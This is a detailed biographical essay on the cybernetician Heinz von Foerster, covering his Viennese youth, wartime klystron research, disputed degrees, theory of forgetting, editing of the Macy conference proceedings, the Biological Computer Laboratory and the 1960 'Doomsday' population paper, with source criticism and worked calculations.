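# Heinz von Foerster's career, from Viennese physics to Illinois cybernetics

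## Who was Heinz von Foerster, and what had he done by 1945?

Heinz von Foerster (1911–2002) was a Viennese physicist who became a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals, machines and societies. He moved to the United States in 1949, aged thirty-seven, and nearly all the work he is known for came later. In 1958 he opened the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois, where engineers, biologists and philosophers studied computation in living things. His best-known idea, second-order cybernetics, is that the description of a system has to include the observer who gives it. The historian Albert Müller (2002), in *Heinz von Foerster (1911-2002)*, also credits him with a breakthrough in the theory of self-organizing systems, whose internal order increases without an outside plan.

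Cybernetics centres on feedback, the return of part of a system's output to its input. A thermostat, for example, switches on the heating when the room is too cold, and the heating raises the temperature until the thermostat switches it off. A loop like this, in which an effect acts back on its own cause, is called circular causality. The London *Times* obituary, reprinted as *Heinz von Foerster* (2003), calls it "the real heart of cybernetics". The thermostat's feedback is negative, meaning that it reduces a deviation, while positive feedback enlarges one. Kaspar (2012), in *Kybernetische Ethik*, a Vienna philosophy thesis on von Foerster, gives avalanches and stock-market crashes as examples of positive feedback.

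### Family, the Vienna Circle and Wittgenstein

Von Foerster distrusted academic disciplines all his life and traced the distrust to his childhood. In *Interview with Heinz von Foerster*, he told Franchi, Güzeldere and Minch about sitting under the piano while the adults talked, in a family where everyone argued about art, politics and philosophy at once. The busiest house belonged to his maternal grandmother, the feminist Marie Lang. According to Poerksen (1998), in *Die Entdeckung des Möglichen*, his mother often took him there after his father became a prisoner of war in Serbia at the start of the First World War. As a teenager he trained himself as a stage magician with a friend, whom Kaspar identifies as his cousin Martin Lang. He later described conjuring as his first lesson in how people come to know things, because magician and audience invent a world of surprises together.

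Von Foerster's philosophical education came partly from the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers, mathematicians and scientists who met around Moritz Schlick in the 1920s and 1930s. They wanted philosophy to use the tools of logic and science, and they dismissed as meaningless any statement that neither logic nor experience could check. It is uncertain how close von Foerster was to them. Markoff (2002), in the *New York Times* obituary *Heinz von Foerster, a Leading Information Theorist, Dies at 90*, dates the contact to his high-school years. Kaspar says he attended lectures by some of the members, on ethics, logic and the theory of knowledge, from 1933, when he was already a physics student. He may have become interested at school and attended the lectures later. In either case he was a listener and not a member, and the obituary's phrase "educated in philosophy and logic by the Vienna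 Circle" somewhat overstates the connection.

Poerksen seems right that von Foerster kept the Vienna Circle's habit of arguing across disciplines but not its doctrine. In particular, he gave up the conviction of Rudolf Carnap, the Circle's best-known logician, that symbols have firm points of contact with the world.

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* mattered to von Foerster earlier and for longer. It is a short book of numbered propositions on the limits of what language can express. Kaspar reports that von Foerster learned it by heart as a boy and quoted from it at every opportunity. Whenever he wrote about ethics, he kept in mind its statement that ethics cannot be put into words.

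Von Foerster was not Wittgenstein's nephew, as some introductions to his work claim. His mother, Lilith, was Marie Lang's daughter and his father was Emil von Förster, so neither was Wittgenstein's sibling, and Wittgenstein never married, so he wasn't an uncle by marriage either. A looser connection is harder to rule out. Markoff's obituary counts Wittgenstein among the relatives, the *Times* obituary includes him in a list of "friends and relatives", and the University of Illinois Archives, which hold von Foerster's papers, call him a family friend. Neither obituary gives a line of descent or a marriage linking the families. Kaspar places Wittgenstein among the people outside the family who shaped von Foerster. She says the uncle who influenced him was Erwin Lang, who had spent years in China and came home with an interest in Buddhism and Taoism.

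### From technical physics to radar

In 1930 von Foerster enrolled in technical physics at Vienna's technical university, the Technische Hochschule. According to Müller's *A Brief History of the BCL*, he left before finishing to work for a firm that made instruments for physics research. Kaspar adds that a job took him to Cologne, and that he resigned when the company noticed his talent for selling and wanted to make him a sales representative. He returned to Vienna, and in 1939 he married the actress Mai Stürmer.

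The couple then moved to Berlin, where he worked on short radio waves and on plasma, gas ionised enough to conduct electricity. Austria-Forum's *Foerster, Heinz von*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of Austria, dates this work from 1939. Markoff places him in radar laboratories. These accounts are consistent, because radar works by sending out radio pulses and timing their echoes, and shorter waves allow a narrower beam from an antenna of the same size. Much of the research therefore went into tubes that could produce short waves at useful strength. In 1942 the family moved to Silesia because of the war and his work. Neither Kaspar nor the obituaries name the firms or laboratories that employed him, so this is the least documented part of his biography.

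The University of Vienna's *Heinz von Foerster Bibliographie* lists only one publication before 1948, a five-page paper from 1943 titled "Über das Leistungsproblem beim Klystron" ("On the power problem in the klystron"). It appeared in the reports of the Lilienthal-Gesellschaft, a German society for aviation research.

A klystron is a vacuum tube that amplifies or generates microwaves. It does so by bunching electrons. A steady beam, accelerated by a voltage V₀ to a speed v₀, passes through a metal cavity in which a weaker voltage V₁ oscillates. Electrons that cross while this voltage pushes them forward speed up, and those that cross half a cycle later slow down, so that an electron crossing at time t leaves with a speed of roughly

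v = v₀ (1 + (V₁ / 2V₀) sin ωt),

where ω is the frequency of the oscillation in radians per second. The beam then drifts through an empty stretch of tube. Fast electrons catch up with slow ones that set out earlier, and the even stream turns into a series of dense bunches. When the bunches reach a second cavity at the right moment in its cycle, the field there brakes them and takes up their energy, which leaves the tube as a stronger microwave signal.

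The second cavity cannot collect all of the beam's energy, because some electrons always arrive between the bunches. In the simplest theory of a two-cavity tube, at most about 58 per cent of the beam's power can become microwaves. Real tubes convert less, partly because electrons repel one another and spread the bunches out. The title of the 1943 paper suggests that it dealt with such questions about the power a klystron can deliver. Von Foerster continued to work on them in Illinois, where he published on short electron bunches in 1954 and on the mutual repulsion of electrons in dense beams in 1956.

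Müller places the work in advanced basic research within Nazi weapons research, and adds in a note that, as far as is known, von Foerster produced no results with direct or indirect military applications. In the German original (Müller 2000, in *Eine kurze Geschichte des BCL*), Müller writes instead that there were no results "usable" for the war, directly or indirectly, and puts "usable" in quotation marks. The German version is easier to accept, since a five-page paper on tube physics, printed in 1943, may well have changed nothing at the front. But the klystron was a radar component and the paper appeared in the reports of an aviation research society, so it is hard to see how its subject could lack even an indirect military application.

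Müller also mentions unpublished internal reports that von Foerster wrote on projects then under way. They would be the natural evidence on this point, but Müller cites none of them for his verdict. It seems fair to say that nobody has shown a military use for von Foerster's work, but not that it had none.

### Jewish ancestry and a post in Berlin

Because von Foerster had one Jewish grandfather, the Nazi racial laws classed him as a "Mischling" of the second degree. He still took a research post in Berlin, the capital of the Reich. Poerksen explains the move by the family's prominence in Vienna, where people knew about the grandfather, whereas nobody in Berlin did.

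Distance alone would not have protected him from a request for papers. Markoff cites von Foerster's son Thomas, who said that an employer chose not to press his father for documents about the family. Thomas was a child during the war and must have heard this from his parents, but it is plausible, since a laboratory short of physicists had reason not to ask. Müller writes only that von Foerster came through with a good deal of "camouflage". His protection was therefore informal and depended on his never dealing with an office that insisted on the certificate.

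### The disputed degrees

The Illinois Archives list a physics degree from the Technische Hochschule in 1935 and a doctorate in physics from the University of Breslau, in Silesia, in 1944. Müller disputes both, saying that von Foerster left Vienna without a degree. By his account, von Foerster submitted a dissertation at Breslau in 1944 and took the examinations, but never received the doctorate because he could not produce the "Ariernachweis", the proof of "Aryan" descent that the university required.

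Several other sources agree with the Archives that von Foerster earned a doctorate. Markoff writes that he received it, and the *Times* that he completed it. Hutchinson (2004), in *Von Foerster made Illinois a cybernetics "nerve center"*, an article for the newsletter of von Foerster's old department, says he earned a PhD at Breslau, and the University of Illinois' *Heinz von Foerster*, a web page for a campus tour, has almost the same sentence. These accounts are not independent, and none of them cites a Breslau record. The campus page lists Müller's history among its sources without mentioning that Müller contradicts it. Kaspar, like Müller, reports that Breslau turned him down, but her footnote cites Müller.

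Müller does not cite a university record either. His history rests on interviews with von Foerster over several years and on von Foerster's private archive, but his note on the degrees cites no document from that archive. His account of Breslau is still the better supported one. It explains the rival story, since a man who had written the dissertation and passed the examinations could easily be described as a doctor of physics in a later summary. It also agrees with what Markoff and Poerksen independently report about the Jewish grandfather. Müller became a friend and admirer of von Foerster and had no motive to deny him a degree. A graduation register from Breslau could prove Müller wrong, but nobody in the dispute has produced one.

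Von Foerster probably did not earn a degree in Vienna, though this is less certain than the conclusion about Breslau. The Archives give a specific year, 1935, which would suit a student who enrolled in 1930, and Poerksen places the job in Cologne after his studies, whereas Kaspar places it in the middle of them. Müller, who says there was no degree, does not explain on what basis Breslau accepted a candidate without a first degree. But he had questioned von Foerster at length and repeated the claim in both the history and the obituary, while the Archives give no source for their date.

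### How far to trust his own account

Much of this story comes from what von Foerster himself said decades later. Müller thanks him for patiently answering his questions "again and again". Kaspar observes that von Foerster wrote hardly any books, and that most of the literature on his ideas consists of lectures and conversations that other people wrote down. Her sketch of his early life draws largely on such conversations. Markoff takes the scene under the piano from the interview with Franchi and colleagues.

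He was also a very good storyteller, and some of his stories are suspiciously neat. Frau Grill, the caretaker in his parents' building, used to warn him that everything he did would come back to him. Kaspar reports that he later described this as his first encounter with circularity, which it may have been. Other claims fail a simple check. He told Franchi and colleagues that his grandmother published the first women's journal in Europe, but her journal, *Dokumente der Frauen*, began in 1899, fifty years after Louise Otto's *Frauen-Zeitung* in Saxony. *Jan Klaus Müggenburg* (Bogner 2019), a review of Müggenburg's book on the Illinois laboratory, repeats the book's description of him as a "conjuring cyberneticist" who knew how to work with an audience's expectations. That description concerns his machines, but a reader of his reminiscences should probably keep it in mind.

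In Heidelberg in 1996, Albert Müller and the sociologist Karl H. Müller asked von Foerster about history and objectivity, in a conversation printed as von Foerster, Müller and Müller (1997), *Im Goldenen Hecht*. He told them about a school of journalism with the motto "Tell it like it is" carved over its entrance. He had replied to the school, "It is as you tell it." He argued that nobody can repeat or reconstruct the past, and that we have only what people say about it, filtered through their language, perception and culture. Asked whether history was fact or fiction, he chose fiction, and said this was why he enjoyed reading it.

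Von Foerster did not mean that any version of history will do. When Albert Müller pressed him, he agreed to treat history as fact for the sake of argument, and said that stating a fact invites people to doubt it. He thought someone would always turn up with another document, and history would become a discussion among people who see it differently. The dispute over his degrees is such a discussion, and it still has few documents to draw on. Two items from the period do not depend on his memory. They are the klystron paper and a 1945 manuscript notebook in his archive, which contains his first notes towards a theory of how people remember and forget.

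## How did he get from postwar Vienna to a professorship in Illinois?

After the war von Foerster returned to Allied-occupied Vienna. Müller reports that he earned half of his income from technical work for a communications company and the other half as a journalist at Rot-Weiss-Rot, the American occupation authorities' radio station, where he covered politics and society as well as science. Research was more or less a hobby, but it produced a forty-page book about forgetting, *Das Gedächtnis* ("Memory"), dated 1948, and this book took him to America.

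### A theory of forgetting

Von Foerster (2003), in *Understanding Understanding*, traced the idea to his schooldays. He was bad at remembering dates, so he drew himself a timeline on a logarithmic scale, which gives recent years much more room than distant ones. The dates he filled in turned out to lie fairly evenly along it. He concluded that people forget at a rate proportional to what they still have in store. If N is the amount remembered at time t, and N₀ the amount at the start, this means

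dN/dt = −λN, and therefore N = N₀e^(−λt),

where λ is the rate of forgetting. Radioactive atoms decay by the same law, and half of the store is gone after a time of 0.69/λ.

The timeline doesn't really support this law. Dates spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale thin out in proportion to 1/t, so ten times as far back there are a tenth as many per year. Exponential decay would eventually thin them out much faster.

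Von Foerster found the measurements he needed in a psychology textbook by Hubert Rohracher, which he came across in a Vienna bookshop soon after the war. It contained the "forgetting curve" that the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus had published in 1885. Riegler explains in *Constructive Memory* (2005) that Ebbinghaus tested only himself. He learned lists of meaningless syllables, waited, and measured how much less time he needed to learn them again. The saving was about 58 per cent after 19 minutes, 44 per cent after an hour, 34 per cent after a day and 28 per cent after two days.

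Von Foerster tried to fit a decaying exponential to Ebbinghaus's forgetting curve and failed. A simple calculation, not his own, illustrates why. If memory falls from 100 to 58 per cent in 19 minutes, its half-life is about 24 minutes. Only 17 per cent should then be left after 63 minutes, when Ebbinghaus took his next measurement, but he still saved 44 per cent. After a day, almost nothing should be left. Riegler calls the curve exponential but notes that it flattens out at about 30 per cent, which a pure exponential cannot do.

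Von Foerster's solution was that recalling something also renews it. The curve therefore mixes forgetting with relearning, and when he added a term for relearning, he wrote, the equation fitted the data very well. A simple equation of this kind (again an illustration) is

dx/dt = −kx + rx(1 − x),

where x is the share of the material still in memory. The first term is plain decay at a rate k. The second is renewal at a rate r, and it needs both something that is still there to recall and something lost to restore. The share no longer runs down to zero but settles at 1 − k/r. If it settles at 30 per cent and passes through 58 per cent at 19 minutes, it stands at 38 per cent after 63 minutes. That is much closer to the measured 44 than 17 was, and the decay underneath has a half-life of about 15 minutes.

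Von Foerster's justification for the extra term rests on a mistake about Ebbinghaus's experiment. He remembered Ebbinghaus testing a group of volunteers on the same list over several days, so that every test refreshed what they knew. But Ebbinghaus relearned each list only once, at the end of its interval, so no earlier test could have refreshed it. The equation could still hold if the brain renews impressions by itself between tests, but that renewal would be an assumption, and Ebbinghaus's method provides no evidence for it.

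Finally, von Foerster needed to find something in the brain that decays at the right speed. He proposed that large molecules, which he called "mems" by analogy with genes, carry the elementary impressions. He took the physics from Erwin Schrödinger, who had described the gene as a molecule that stays in one energy state because an energy barrier separates it from the next. In von Foerster's version, learning lifts a molecule to a higher energy level, and forgetting happens when it falls back. Each molecule has the same small chance of falling in any given minute, so a large number of them decay exponentially. He was delighted to find that the known rates of such changes roughly matched Ebbinghaus's data.

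This match is weaker evidence than it sounds. In Schrödinger's model, the lifetime of a state grows exponentially with the barrier's height. A barrier 30 times the typical heat energy of a molecule gives a lifetime of about a tenth of a second, one about 39 times that energy gives several minutes, and one 50 times that energy gives more than a year. Across such a range, some molecular state will match almost any rate of forgetting.

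Von Foerster later gave up the idea of memory as a store. He argued that recognising Uncle Joe from a stored picture would require a little demon in the head to find the right picture and know what Uncle Joe means, so the demon would need a memory of its own. The objection also applies to *Das Gedächtnis*, which explains how long an impression lasts but not how anyone finds it again.

### Schrödinger's verdict

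Von Foerster described his idea about molecules to the Viennese psychiatrist Viktor Frankl, who urged him to publish it and sent the manuscript to his own publisher, Deuticke. Deuticke respected Frankl as a therapist but was less sure of his judgment of mathematics, so he asked Schrödinger, whom he also published, for an opinion. By von Foerster's account, Schrödinger replied from Ireland that he did not believe a word of it but could find no error in the mathematics, which was enough for Deuticke to publish it.

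The dates make this story a little doubtful. Müller cites a letter that Schrödinger wrote to Hans Deuticke on 16 December 1948, and treats it as a response to the published book. If this letter is the famous verdict, Deuticke either printed the book in the last two weeks of the year or had already printed it before he received the letter. There may have been an earlier letter.

Hardly anyone in Vienna noticed the book. The publisher's correspondence shows low sales, and the university's psychologists, including Rohracher, were studying memory in entirely different ways.

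### From New York to McCulloch

In 1949 Ilse Nelson, the best friend of von Foerster's wife, invited him to the United States. She had escaped from the Nazis and settled in New York. He passed his paper around informally there, according to the campus page *Heinz von Foerster*, and in February he went to Chicago to explain his theory at the university's medical school there. At the school he met Warren McCulloch, a neuropsychiatrist who with the logician Walter Pitts had shown in 1943 that networks of idealised nerve cells can carry out logical operations.

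Von Foerster called it "pure coincidence" that he came into McCulloch's circle. According to the University of Vienna's *Sammlung von Korrespondenzstücken anlässlich der Geburt von Heinz von Foerster*, which describes the letters and cards his mother kept from his birth in 1911, Maja Unna put the two men in touch. Her parents, Esther and Stefan Grossmann, were among those who had sent congratulations. It was a coincidence that von Foerster's book suited McCulloch, but it reached him through the Viennese family connections that von Foerster had grown up with.

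Von Foerster's paper suited McCulloch, who lacked a good account of lasting memory. In *Summary of the Points of Agreement Reached in the Previous Nine Conferences*, McCulloch recalled that he and Pitts had suggested that nerve impulses circle in closed loops, which could explain brief memories. He thought such loops were logically sufficient to explain all memory but physiologically unlikely to do so, and a change in a molecule was an obvious alternative. According to von Foerster, McCulloch knew of no other paper whose theoretical predictions matched experimental results.

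McCulloch also liked the approach's numerical results. Von Foerster estimated that the brain stores between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ bits, based on the speed of access to memory, the number of channels and the half-life of a trace. John Stroud, another speaker at the Macy conferences, reached a similar figure by assuming that the mind takes ten snapshots a second, each of a thousand bits, or about 10¹³ bits in sixty years of waking life. Von Foerster's mechanism would need about 0.02 watt, less than a thousandth of the 24 watts that McCulloch gave for the whole brain.

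### The Macy conferences

McCulloch invited him to speak at the next Macy conference, on 24 and 25 March 1949. It was the sixth of ten meetings funded between 1946 and 1953 by the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, which mainly supported medical research. McCulloch chaired all ten. The regular members included the mathematicians Norbert Wiener and John von Neumann and the anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, attended three of the later meetings as a guest. According to Pias (2004) in *Cybernetics*, McCulloch carefully balanced the disciplines, with three mathematicians, three physiologists, three psychiatrists and so on. He turned away people who asked to come. Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and Alan Turing were among those who declined his invitations.

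The meetings grew out of Wiener's work on feedback, which seemed to apply to steam engines, nervous systems and societies. Opinions of the results differed. The geneticist Max Delbrück attended in 1948 and never came back. According to the American Society for Cybernetics' *Summary*, a chronicle of the series, he later called that meeting "vacuous in the extreme and positively inane". Pias found that reviewers of the printed volumes were mostly polite but complained of loose reasoning and said nobody could summarise the contents.

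The sixth conference opened with a message from von Neumann, who was absent. He had calculated that the brain has too few neurons to account for what people can do, and suggested that the chemistry inside the neuron must also contribute. This would have been a good introduction to von Foerster's theory of memory molecules, but Pitts showed that the calculation was invalid, and the discussion ended there. When von Foerster's turn came, the audience received him politely.

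The group then made him editor of its proceedings, although his English was poor. Müller and the American Society for Cybernetics both say it chose him partly because the work would force him to improve his English. Mead and the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber became his assistant editors.

Von Foerster found the title of the series, "Circular Causal and Feedback Mechanisms in Biological and Social Systems", long and hard to manage. He proposed calling it "Cybernetics", which Wiener had used as a book title the year before. The others agreed enthusiastically and, according to von Foerster's reminiscences, Wiener left the room to hide his tears. The change of name itself is certain, because the volume for 1949 has the new word in front of the old title.

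No proceedings of the first five meetings had been published, so von Foerster had no model to follow. He printed the lectures along with the interruptions, in which people from one field asked those from another what they meant. Müller's German history quotes him as calling these discussions cooperative and not competitive. (The English translation mistakenly applies the phrase to von Foerster himself.) The discussions could still be rough. In 1952 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby presented his homeostat, a machine that restored its own stability after a disturbance. The engineer Julian Bigelow told him it might be "a beautiful replica of something, but heaven only knows what".

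Making the published discussions lively took a good deal of work. At first von Foerster had to construct a fluent conversation from shorthand notes alone. In September 1949 Stroud wrote to urge the use of tape recorders and offered to bring his own. Even then the editors rearranged and condensed, though von Foerster wanted to keep first names and some of the jokes and "acidities", which he compared to enzymes that set off otherwise sluggish reactions. Speakers could also review their remarks before publication and delete the most objectionable ones. The volumes are therefore not transcripts, and they are biased towards disagreement because McCulloch deliberately gave the floor to whoever objected, while those who understood and agreed left "nary a trace".

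Von Foerster tried to describe all this in a foreword to the eighth volume. His draft discussed how much tone of voice, gestures and glances mattered at the table. It also argued that after six years the group had no common jargon, and that its members communicated by sharing models. In February 1952 Teuber sent the text back with hardly a word of the original left, and asked whether von Foerster still recognised his child. Pias cautiously suggests that the cuts removed the beginnings of a second-order cybernetics, because von Foerster had been describing how cyberneticians describe things. This is probably too generous. Von Foerster had noticed that observers affect the record, but he had no theory of it yet, and the only explicit discussion of the observer at the conferences came from others, at the sixth meeting.

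The tenth and last conference took place in April 1953. Teuber thought its discussions so empty that he threatened to resign if anyone published them, and the final volume, released in 1955, contains only the papers.

### Electron tubes and a year of physiology

In 1949, McCulloch helped von Foerster find a post in the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois in Urbana, where his wartime experience with tubes counted for more than his disputed doctorate. The university's library dates his professorship from that year, but an author's note on the wiki page *Literature/1990/Foerster* dates it from 1951. He may have joined the department in 1949 and become a professor two years later.

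He ran the Electron Tube Laboratory, which worked mainly on producing and detecting electromagnetic waves a millimetre long or shorter, and on measuring events that lasted from tens of nanoseconds down to one nanosecond. One cycle of a one-millimetre wave lasts about three trillionths of a second, and a tube like the klystron has to deliver its bunches of electrons within a fraction of that time. In the 1950s transistors were replacing tubes in more and more devices, and von Foerster was already hoping to work on cybernetics full-time. He had also lost what Müller calls his intellectual centre when the Macy conferences ended.

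According to the University of Illinois Archives, he received a Guggenheim Fellowship in 1956, which gave him a way out. He spent one semester of his sabbatical studying the physiology of the nervous system with McCulloch, who had moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He spent the other in Mexico working with Arturo Rosenblueth, a physiologist and another founding member of the Macy group.

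Rosenblueth had studied muscles as feedback systems. A muscle contracts when stretched, which normally steadies a limb. If the response is too strong, each contraction sets off the next and the limb begins to jerk rhythmically, a condition called clonus. Rosenblueth, Pitts and Wiener had analysed clonus mathematically and reported on it at a Macy conference. Von Foerster wrote his own manuscript during the sabbatical, "Phenomenology of External and Internal Work in the Active Whole Muscle", dated May 1957 and unpublished at the time. Judging by the title, he approached a muscle much as he had approached the klystron, by asking where the energy goes.

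Müller thinks this training gave von Foerster enough standing in biology for the university to let him do as he liked. He gave up the tube laboratory, and on 1 January 1958 he opened the Biological Computer Laboratory.

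## What did his Biological Computer Laboratory do, and who paid for it?

Von Foerster wanted to find out how living things compute and to build machines that work on the same principles. He modelled the laboratory on the Macy conferences, which had brought together people from different fields, but his engineers, biologists and philosophers also had a workshop. For the first ten years the staff did almost no teaching. Students earned a wage on research projects and followed no set course. According to Müller, almost all the laboratory's money came from outside the university.

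### Staff and sponsors

The best-known recruit was Ashby, the builder of the homeostat, who was a professor at the laboratory from 1961. The German-born philosopher Gotthard Günther, who worked on logics with more than two truth values, came through McCulloch and became a professor there in 1967. Gordon Pask, an English builder of teaching machines, and the Swedish logician Lars Löfgren came as visiting professors and kept in touch afterwards. Von Foerster was the one person who talked to everybody, and the group was hardly a team. The Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana, a later guest, could not remember anything like a laboratory meeting, and Müller says the pattern of citations confirms the lack of teamwork.

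Müller reprints the laboratory's own list of 25 grants and contracts. The first, from the Office of Naval Research, began on the day the laboratory opened and was titled "Toward the Realization of Biological Computers". Fifteen came from the Air Force. The Public Health Service and the National Science Foundation gave two each, and the remaining five came from the Army, NASA, the federal Office of Education and two private foundations. The list doesn't include amounts, so the Air Force's share of the money may differ from its share of the grants.

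Most of the Air Force grants paid for basic research under very broad titles, such as "Theory and Circuitry of Systems with Mind-Like Behavior". Several supported Günther's work on many-valued logic, which had no obvious military use. Müller explains that the Air Force and Navy had enormous budgets for non-military basic research in these years. He adds that the laboratory never supplied a product that the military used or considered valuable.

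In 1959 the Air Force commissioned research from the laboratory on how mammals analyse sound, and got a machine called the Dynamic Signal Analyzer. Asaro describes it in detail in *Heinz von Foerster and the Bio-Computing Movements of the 1960s*. The machine was modelled on the basilar membrane, a strip of tissue in the inner ear that responds to different frequencies at different places. Murray Babcock, one of von Foerster's doctoral students, and his colleagues imitated the membrane with a bank of electronic filters that all worked at once, each tuned to its own frequency. A single tone excited several neighbouring filters, so further circuits sharpened the response before displaying it on oscilloscopes. The engineers hoped to use the analyzer to find patterns in speech.

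The laboratory sent the finished analyzer to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio. Paul Weston, an engineer at the laboratory, told Asaro in 2004 that he did not know what experiments the Air Force had done with it. But Müller's list includes two more Air Force contracts, starting in 1963 and 1965, to study what the analyzer could do, so somebody at the base presumably thought it was worth the money.

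### Order from noise

The laboratory's main theoretical subject was self-organization. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system, roughly its disorder, never decreases. Yet organisms grow, and evolution has produced more complex ones. Von Foerster addressed this puzzle in 1959 at the first conference on self-organizing systems, and his lecture appeared in print in 1960. He opened with the thesis that there are no self-organizing systems, meaning that no system can organize itself in isolation. An organism takes in energy and order from its surroundings, so its own order can increase while total entropy rises.

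To say when a system is organising itself, he needed a measure of order, and he borrowed one from Shannon's information theory:

R = 1 − H/Hmax.

R is called redundancy. H is the entropy of the system, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each of its states, and Hmax is the value H would have if all the states were equally likely. R is 0 when all the states are equally likely and 1 when the system is certain to be in one particular state. A system organises itself, in von Foerster's sense, as long as R is rising.

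Take a system with four states. If they are equally probable, H and Hmax are both 2 bits and R is 0. If the probabilities change to 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, then

H = 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits,

and R = 1 − 1.75/2 = 0.125. The system has become a little more predictable.

R can also rise when Hmax grows. In general it rises whenever

H × dHmax/dt > Hmax × dH/dt.

If the same system gains four more possible states but never enters them, H stays at 1.75 bits while Hmax rises to 3 and R to about 0.42, although the system behaves as before. R therefore depends on which states an observer counts as possible, which is a weakness if it is supposed to measure something in the system alone. Von Foerster later put much more emphasis on the observer's role in such descriptions.

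He illustrated this with a box of small cubes with magnetised faces. On each cube, the three faces that met at one corner had one polarity and the three that met at the opposite corner had the other. He imagined shaking the box. Cubes that met with attracting faces stuck together, the others bounced apart, and after a while the heap became an intricate structure. Because the shaking was random, he called the principle "order from noise". Schrödinger had already written about order from order and order from disorder.

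The phrase slightly overstates what the cubes show. Shaking supplies energy and rearranges the cubes at random, but which arrangements last depends on how someone magnetised them. With a different pattern of poles, the same shaking would produce a different structure or none. The example does show that nobody has to plan the final shape or guide any cube to its place.

### Doomsday

Von Foerster then treated humanity as a self-organising system. In November 1960 he, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. A Public Health Service grant for research on white blood cells paid for part of the work. The two projects were related, since both dealt with growing populations.

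Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows growth, because more individuals compete for the same food. The three authors argued that people differ from fruit flies because they can communicate and form coalitions. A larger population would then cope better with nature, and its growth rate would rise with its size:

dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k),

where N is the number of people and a₀ and k are constants. At a fixed growth rate, a population doubles at regular intervals and is always finite. Here each doubling takes less time than the one before, and infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. The solution is

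N = K/(t₀ − t)^k,

which becomes infinite at the date t₀. The authors fitted this curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and obtained

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

The formula typically deviated from the estimates by about 7 per cent. Because the exponent is close to 1, the predicted population doubles each time the remaining time halves. Shendruk (2026) calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the population would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. The table compares the formula's values for 1 January of each year with rounded United Nations estimates.

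| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" gave its date a margin of 5.5 years either way, so doomsday could have come anywhere from 2021 to 2032. That margin covers only the scatter in the data, not the possibility that the growth law is wrong.

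The press soon dropped the condition that the authors had put under their title, "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". On 19 November, fifteen days after publication, Science News ran the headline *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960). The paper drew so many responses that *Science* printed two batches of letters in 1961, in which the authors defended themselves. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists these letters and the later debate. In April 1962 the authors published a further reply about "projections", which are what would follow if a trend continued, and "forecasts", which are claims about what will happen.

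With this distinction the arithmetic is right, but the law behind it still fails. Under the formula, the population grows by a fraction 0.99/(2026.87 − t) each year, which is 5 per cent in 2007 and more than 50 per cent at the start of 2025. Large populations have rarely had more than about five births a year per hundred people, so even if nobody had died, the law would have had to fail about twenty years before doomsday.

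In Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen makes a different objection, that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. This is true of the equation but a bit unfair to the paper. Von Foerster and his coauthors called for a "peoplo-stat", a control like a thermostat that would hold births equal to deaths, and they calculated that the birth rate would have to fall by about half, to slightly more than two children per family. The global birth rate, according to Shendruk, is now roughly half what it was in 1960, although nobody introduced such a control.

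Müller says that the formula outperformed traditional demography into the 1980s. He cites Stuart Umpleby, a former student at the laboratory, whose 1987 article was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to falter only around 1993. The table suggests that the formula was less accurate than these accounts imply. It underestimated the population until the early 1990s, by about a tenth in 1980, and then overestimated it by a rapidly growing amount. In 2000 its figure was about as far too high as it had been too low in 1980. The United Nations' 1958 projection of about 6.3 billion people in 2000 was much closer.

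As the date approached, people who had studied the paper disagreed about how seriously von Foerster had meant it. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, objected to an article in *Science* by Javier Birchenall that had assessed the paper's successes and failure as a prediction. Rocha calls the paper tongue-in-cheek and thinks it was meant to show that past data cannot predict a system that regulates itself, and that people should act before the planet's limits do it for them. The paper certainly calls for action. The lesson about prediction is harder to find there, since von Foerster and his coauthors argued that technology would keep feeding humanity for three more generations because it had done so for a hundred, though they may not have meant that argument seriously either. Rocha relies mainly on the paper's closing discussion and on von Foerster's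 interest in self-organizing systems, and adds that von Foerster explained the point in much the same way when the two discussed the paper.

Von Foerster's papers in Illinois, which MacEachern (2026) examines in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, also contain evidence from the time. In the published version, our great-great-grandchildren "will be squeezed to death". Von Foerster and his co-authors had originally planned to have them choke, and MacEachern thinks they changed it partly because squeezing is funnier. Von Foerster also wrote a withering answer to a letter that *Science* was about to print, learned at the last moment that the letter was a joke, and had to rewrite his answer in a hurry.

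MacEachern also found a long letter from a housewife in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, who had read about the paper in *Time*. She was pregnant again in middle age and described women whom the law forced to bear children they did not want. She wrote that the population problem would soon be solved if women could choose. Von Foerster replied that he agreed wholeheartedly and promised to use what influence he had. His reply suggests that he did not see population growth only as a joke.

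The exact day, Friday 13 November 2026, was almost certainly a joke. Cohen points out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and that a margin of 5.5 years is too wide to predict a specific day. The figure 2026.87, rounded to two decimals, covers about four days in mid-November. A fit would give that figure by chance about once in a hundred times, so von Foerster probably adjusted the last digits, which made no practical difference to the curve.

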